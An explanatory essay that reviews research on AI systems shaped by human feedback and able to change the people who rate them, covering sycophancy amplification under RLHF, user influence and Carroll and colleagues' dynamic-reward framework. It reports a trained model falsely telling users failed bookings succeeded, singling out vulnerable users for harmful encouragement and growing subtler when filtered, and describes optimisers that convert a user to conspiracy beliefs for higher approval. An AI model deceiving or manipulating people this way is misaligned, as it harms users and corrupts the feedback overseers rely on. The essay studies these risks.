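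Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a fixed bias. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than the model's other answers. For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model gives those answers 0.5 points more than the rest. If the usual penalty for straying from the starting model is set so that each point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e, the share of agreeing answers rises to 41%. If the penalty is four times weaker, the share rises to 76%, even though the raters' bias is the same. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

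In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging people in therapy-like chats to act on harmful urges. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

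The model learned to exploit the simulated users in these experiments, but it had no lasting effect on what they wanted because each conversation began with the same kind of user. In one setting, the model could persuade a hesitant user to try something harmful, and the user's later ratings in that conversation depended on the outcome.

### People who change after using the models

Other experiments show real people changing, but with models that weren't learning from them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used no chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier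 conversations. The increase was small, but steeper than with the neutral chatbot.

By the end, people in the sycophantic group also reported lower satisfaction with real social contact, at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people as before. Much of the difference was statistically associated with how close the chatbot came to matching friends and family in making people feel understood. This looks like the standards loop, but with the chatbot raising the standard by which people judged each other. The effect was small, and the study can't show whether it would grow over months.

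In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose after a few minutes, so the choice probably reflects a preference they already had. A company that trained on such choices would make its model more sycophantic, and the three-week study suggests how its users might then change. No participant in these experiments went through the full loop, in which people's choices shape the model and the model then changes those people.

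*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people came to trust a sycophantic model's abilities and morals more within a single sitting. If that trust makes people rate later answers more generously, a company could mistake the effect of flattery for better answers.

Different feedback signals can also move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Using the chatbot brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. The relationship-seeking versions would therefore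 look less appealing over time to a company that trained on enjoyment ratings, but could look more appealing to one that trained on return visits.

Evidence about whole populations is weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back with added authority, until a population becomes confident in something false. In its mathematical model, this outcome requires both a feedback loop and too much trust in the language model's answers. In WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the diversity of ideas fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper presents as partial support for the hypothesis. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

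### When adjusting to each other helps

The same loops can help a learner that uses them well. If Ruth's standard tracks the robot's usual performance, her scores approximate the advantage, so a robot that uses COACH can learn from them even as they fade. Similarly, the Pac-Man programs learned better when their teachers could watch them and step in.

Chan and colleagues measured the gains from mutual adjustment using simulated people in a four-option, 50-round bandit problem. They trained a neural network to act as the machine, first with a correct model of how the person learns, then with a model that assumes the person already knows her tastes and makes only occasional mistakes. The table shows how much reward the machine added over the person acting alone.

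| How the simulated person chooses | Machine with the correct model | Machine that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

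A correct model of how the person learned helped everyone except the one who was already nearly optimal. She did slightly worse, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the network's imperfect training. A machine that assumed the person knew her tastes usually left her worse off than no help. The model of her learning didn't always have to be exact, since a machine built for the person in the first row also helped those in the next three, by between 0.33 and 1.76 points.

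In another version, the machine moved first and could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. After training, it began by trying all the options so that the person could find out what she liked. Then it let her choose and watched to learn her tastes, and finally it gave her the option it had identified as her favourite.

Like the observers of novice demonstrators, this machine relies on tastes being fixed from the start. If serving Ruth ginger made her like it, the result would be the taste loop.

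Chan and colleagues didn't test the machine with real people, and a small follow-up suggests that the gains are easy to lose. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person who dislikes risk and a machine that corrects for it. When the riskier option was better, the machine raised her average total from 82.0 to 84.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), while a rational player earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, she did slightly worse with the machine (159.2) than alone (161.4), because it removed caution that was helping her.

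## Which judgement should count when the person has changed

A rater scored an answer 4 out of 5 a year ago and, having read better answers since, scores it 3 today. A robot has brought Ruth green tea every afternoon, and she now prefers it to the black tea she used to drink. In both cases the learner has two conflicting judgements from one person, and its designer has to choose between them.

If a rater now catches a flaw she used to miss, such as an invented quotation, her later judgement is better informed, and she would have agreed with it earlier had she noticed the flaw. If she has only become stricter, neither score is wrong. A company that wants to know whether the answer would satisfy people today needs her later score, while one that is measuring its model's progress can use either standard as long as it applies the same one throughout.

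Ruth's case is harder. She may like green tea only because the robot kept serving it. It is still her taste, and bringing her green tea today is sensible. But if a month of being served green tea produced her enjoyment, that enjoyment is poor evidence that the robot was right to serve it all month.

### Putting the person inside the model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of them, R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each *cognitive state* θ that the person could be in. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how she values a step, so it lumps together her condition, beliefs, knowledge, standard and goal. The machine's action can change her as well as the world:

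T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′

The same step can have a different value in each cognitive state. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Even if the designer treats θ as one more feature of the situation and goes back to a single reward function, she still has to decide which cognitive state to use in scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can always represent whatever rule she chooses for scoring whole histories, so the difficulty lies in choosing the rule.

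### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores a step at −100 if the machine shows him a theory and at 10 if it does nothing. Seeing one theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores theories at 100 and inaction at −100. If the machine then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The problem is normatively ambiguous because Bob never wants theories in his natural state but always wants them as a conspiracy theorist.

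Suppose the machine maximises in-the-moment approval, the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step.

| Number of steps | Always shows theories | Never shows theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob. A stronger initial objection would only lengthen the horizon needed for this to hold. If he scored the first theory at −10,000, converting him would still be the best policy over 113 steps or more.

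A machine that maximises Bob's initial preferences would leave the natural Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learned his preferences, the machine would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them on his own, the machine would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

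In-the-moment approval can even favour influence that the person opposes in every state. In another of their examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her first state, and at 25 and 20 in her second. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. Influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 185, because influence moves her to the second state, where she scores everything higher. A robot that made Ruth more lenient would gain in the same way. Adding up the scores assumes that a 20 from one state represents stronger approval than a 5 from another, which is doubtful when a person's standard can change.

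### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, testing them on several small examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but a machine could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life. The table shows what the best policy under each rule does to Bob, who starts in his natural state and faces a long horizon, and to Derek, who starts out ambitious.

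| Rule | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
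| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the machine may not change how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with no planning beyond that step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

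Final reward gives the machine the most freedom to influence people. A single theory is enough to make converting Bob the better choice, because the converted Bob scores it at 100 in hindsight, whereas the natural Bob would have scored inaction at 10. Satisfying a person's preferences can also change them. The ambitious Derek wants poetry, but getting it makes him stop wanting it.

The two rules that leave both men alone can be too cautious. The constrained rule would forbid a tutor from changing what a pupil cares about, however much the pupil later valued the change. ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person considers the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other beats for every version. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that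 staying stuck is worst, so the machine may encourage either career. When the versions disagree, the machine often has to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Existing methods already follow some of these rules without stating them. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues place TAMER and recommenders trained for long-term engagement closest to real-time reward. They place reinforcement learning from human feedback closest to final reward, because raters judge finished answers, but note that it can also be seen as myopic.

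### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and a machine acting as her personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. Any rule that depends only on these scores must give the same answer for Diana as for Bob, so a rule against influencing Bob also prevents the machine from nudging Diana to exercise.

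Many people would want the machine to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A critic could reply that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that the theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that a designer could record every such fact in practice. A critic who makes this reply also concedes that a person's scores alone can't distinguish informed change from induced change.

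In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When a pair was repeated, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often for harder pairs. Some people also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices should count more, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier ones should. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

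### Trusting the better-informed self

One answer is to use the judgement the person made when she knew more. This works well when only her beliefs have changed. A designer could score every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that the machine gains nothing by deceiving her. Ruth's judgement after she learns that the gripper slips would then replace her earlier one.

For changes in goals and tastes, the reply depends on an ideal judge. Some philosophers have proposed a fully informed, impartial and calm version of the person, but nobody can reach that state and tell us what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a program could work out the ideal judge's preferences from the flawed signals people give. Knowing more may not settle Ruth's case either, since she could learn everything about both teas and still prefer the one she is used to.

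Waiting to see whether a change lasts is a poor test too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot, some meant to make people stricter and others more lenient, changed how people judged violations of norms. The changes lasted at least two weeks.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses later regret as a test instead. Its instructions for classifying chatbot conversations count a new moral view as distorted if, for example, the user later feels "talked into" it and blames the chatbot. This test identifies people who change back, but it would miss Bob, because he never regrets his conversion while it lasts.

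### Asking for consent

Another reply is that it is acceptable for a machine to change people who consent to the change. The machine would then need to know how a person feels about changing, as well as what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the dynamic-reward model has no direct way to express such feelings.

People may also change their minds after giving consent. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the first instruction takes priority, the assistant must refuse what she now asks for. If the second does, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health until she asks for fast food.

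Some people object to the influence itself. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% would not necessarily consent to it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the less their purchases and engagement show about their welfare. It therefore calls for disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and separate measures of well-being. The robot could tell Ruth that it has served green tea for a month and offer her a week of something else. Her choice after that week would be better evidence of what she prefers than her choice before it.

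### Shortening the horizon

Converting Bob raises the machine's total score only over three or more steps, so a designer could stop the machine from planning that far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that the danger grows with the horizon in a simple class of problems, where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, influence becomes optimal at some long enough horizon, because any one-time loss of score becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

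But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might also let the recommender learn to make the site addictive.

It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may greedily pick whichever video it predicts will lengthen the whole visit most. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that long-term planning would have found.

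### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive notion of the best policy exists when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without such a theory. Their 2022 work on recommenders had already taken a modest approach that didn't need one, in which designers list the changes in taste they trust and flag large departures from them for inspection.

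Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, develop the idea further. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, which is fair, although Taylor's case shows that it doesn't always. They propose that a machine should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits. It may not:

- set her immediate wants too far against her long-term values
- leave her dissatisfied when she looks back
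- move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor
- make her factual beliefs less accurate.

When it is unsure what she wants, it should also keep her options open.

These limits distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the theories would give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise gives Diana none. They also protect Derek, who would look back unhappily. The rule about looking back wouldn't protect Bob by itself, because Kanwal and Tran judge from the person's final state, and the converted Bob is content. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the framework, and they acknowledge that its limits are value judgements. For instance, a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

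Ruth's green tea would probably pass every test except the one that limits how far her preferences may shift. She believes nothing false about it and is happy with it when she looks back. Whether the robot went too far depends on how much a month of tea should be allowed to change a person's taste, and Kanwal and Tran do not set that limit.
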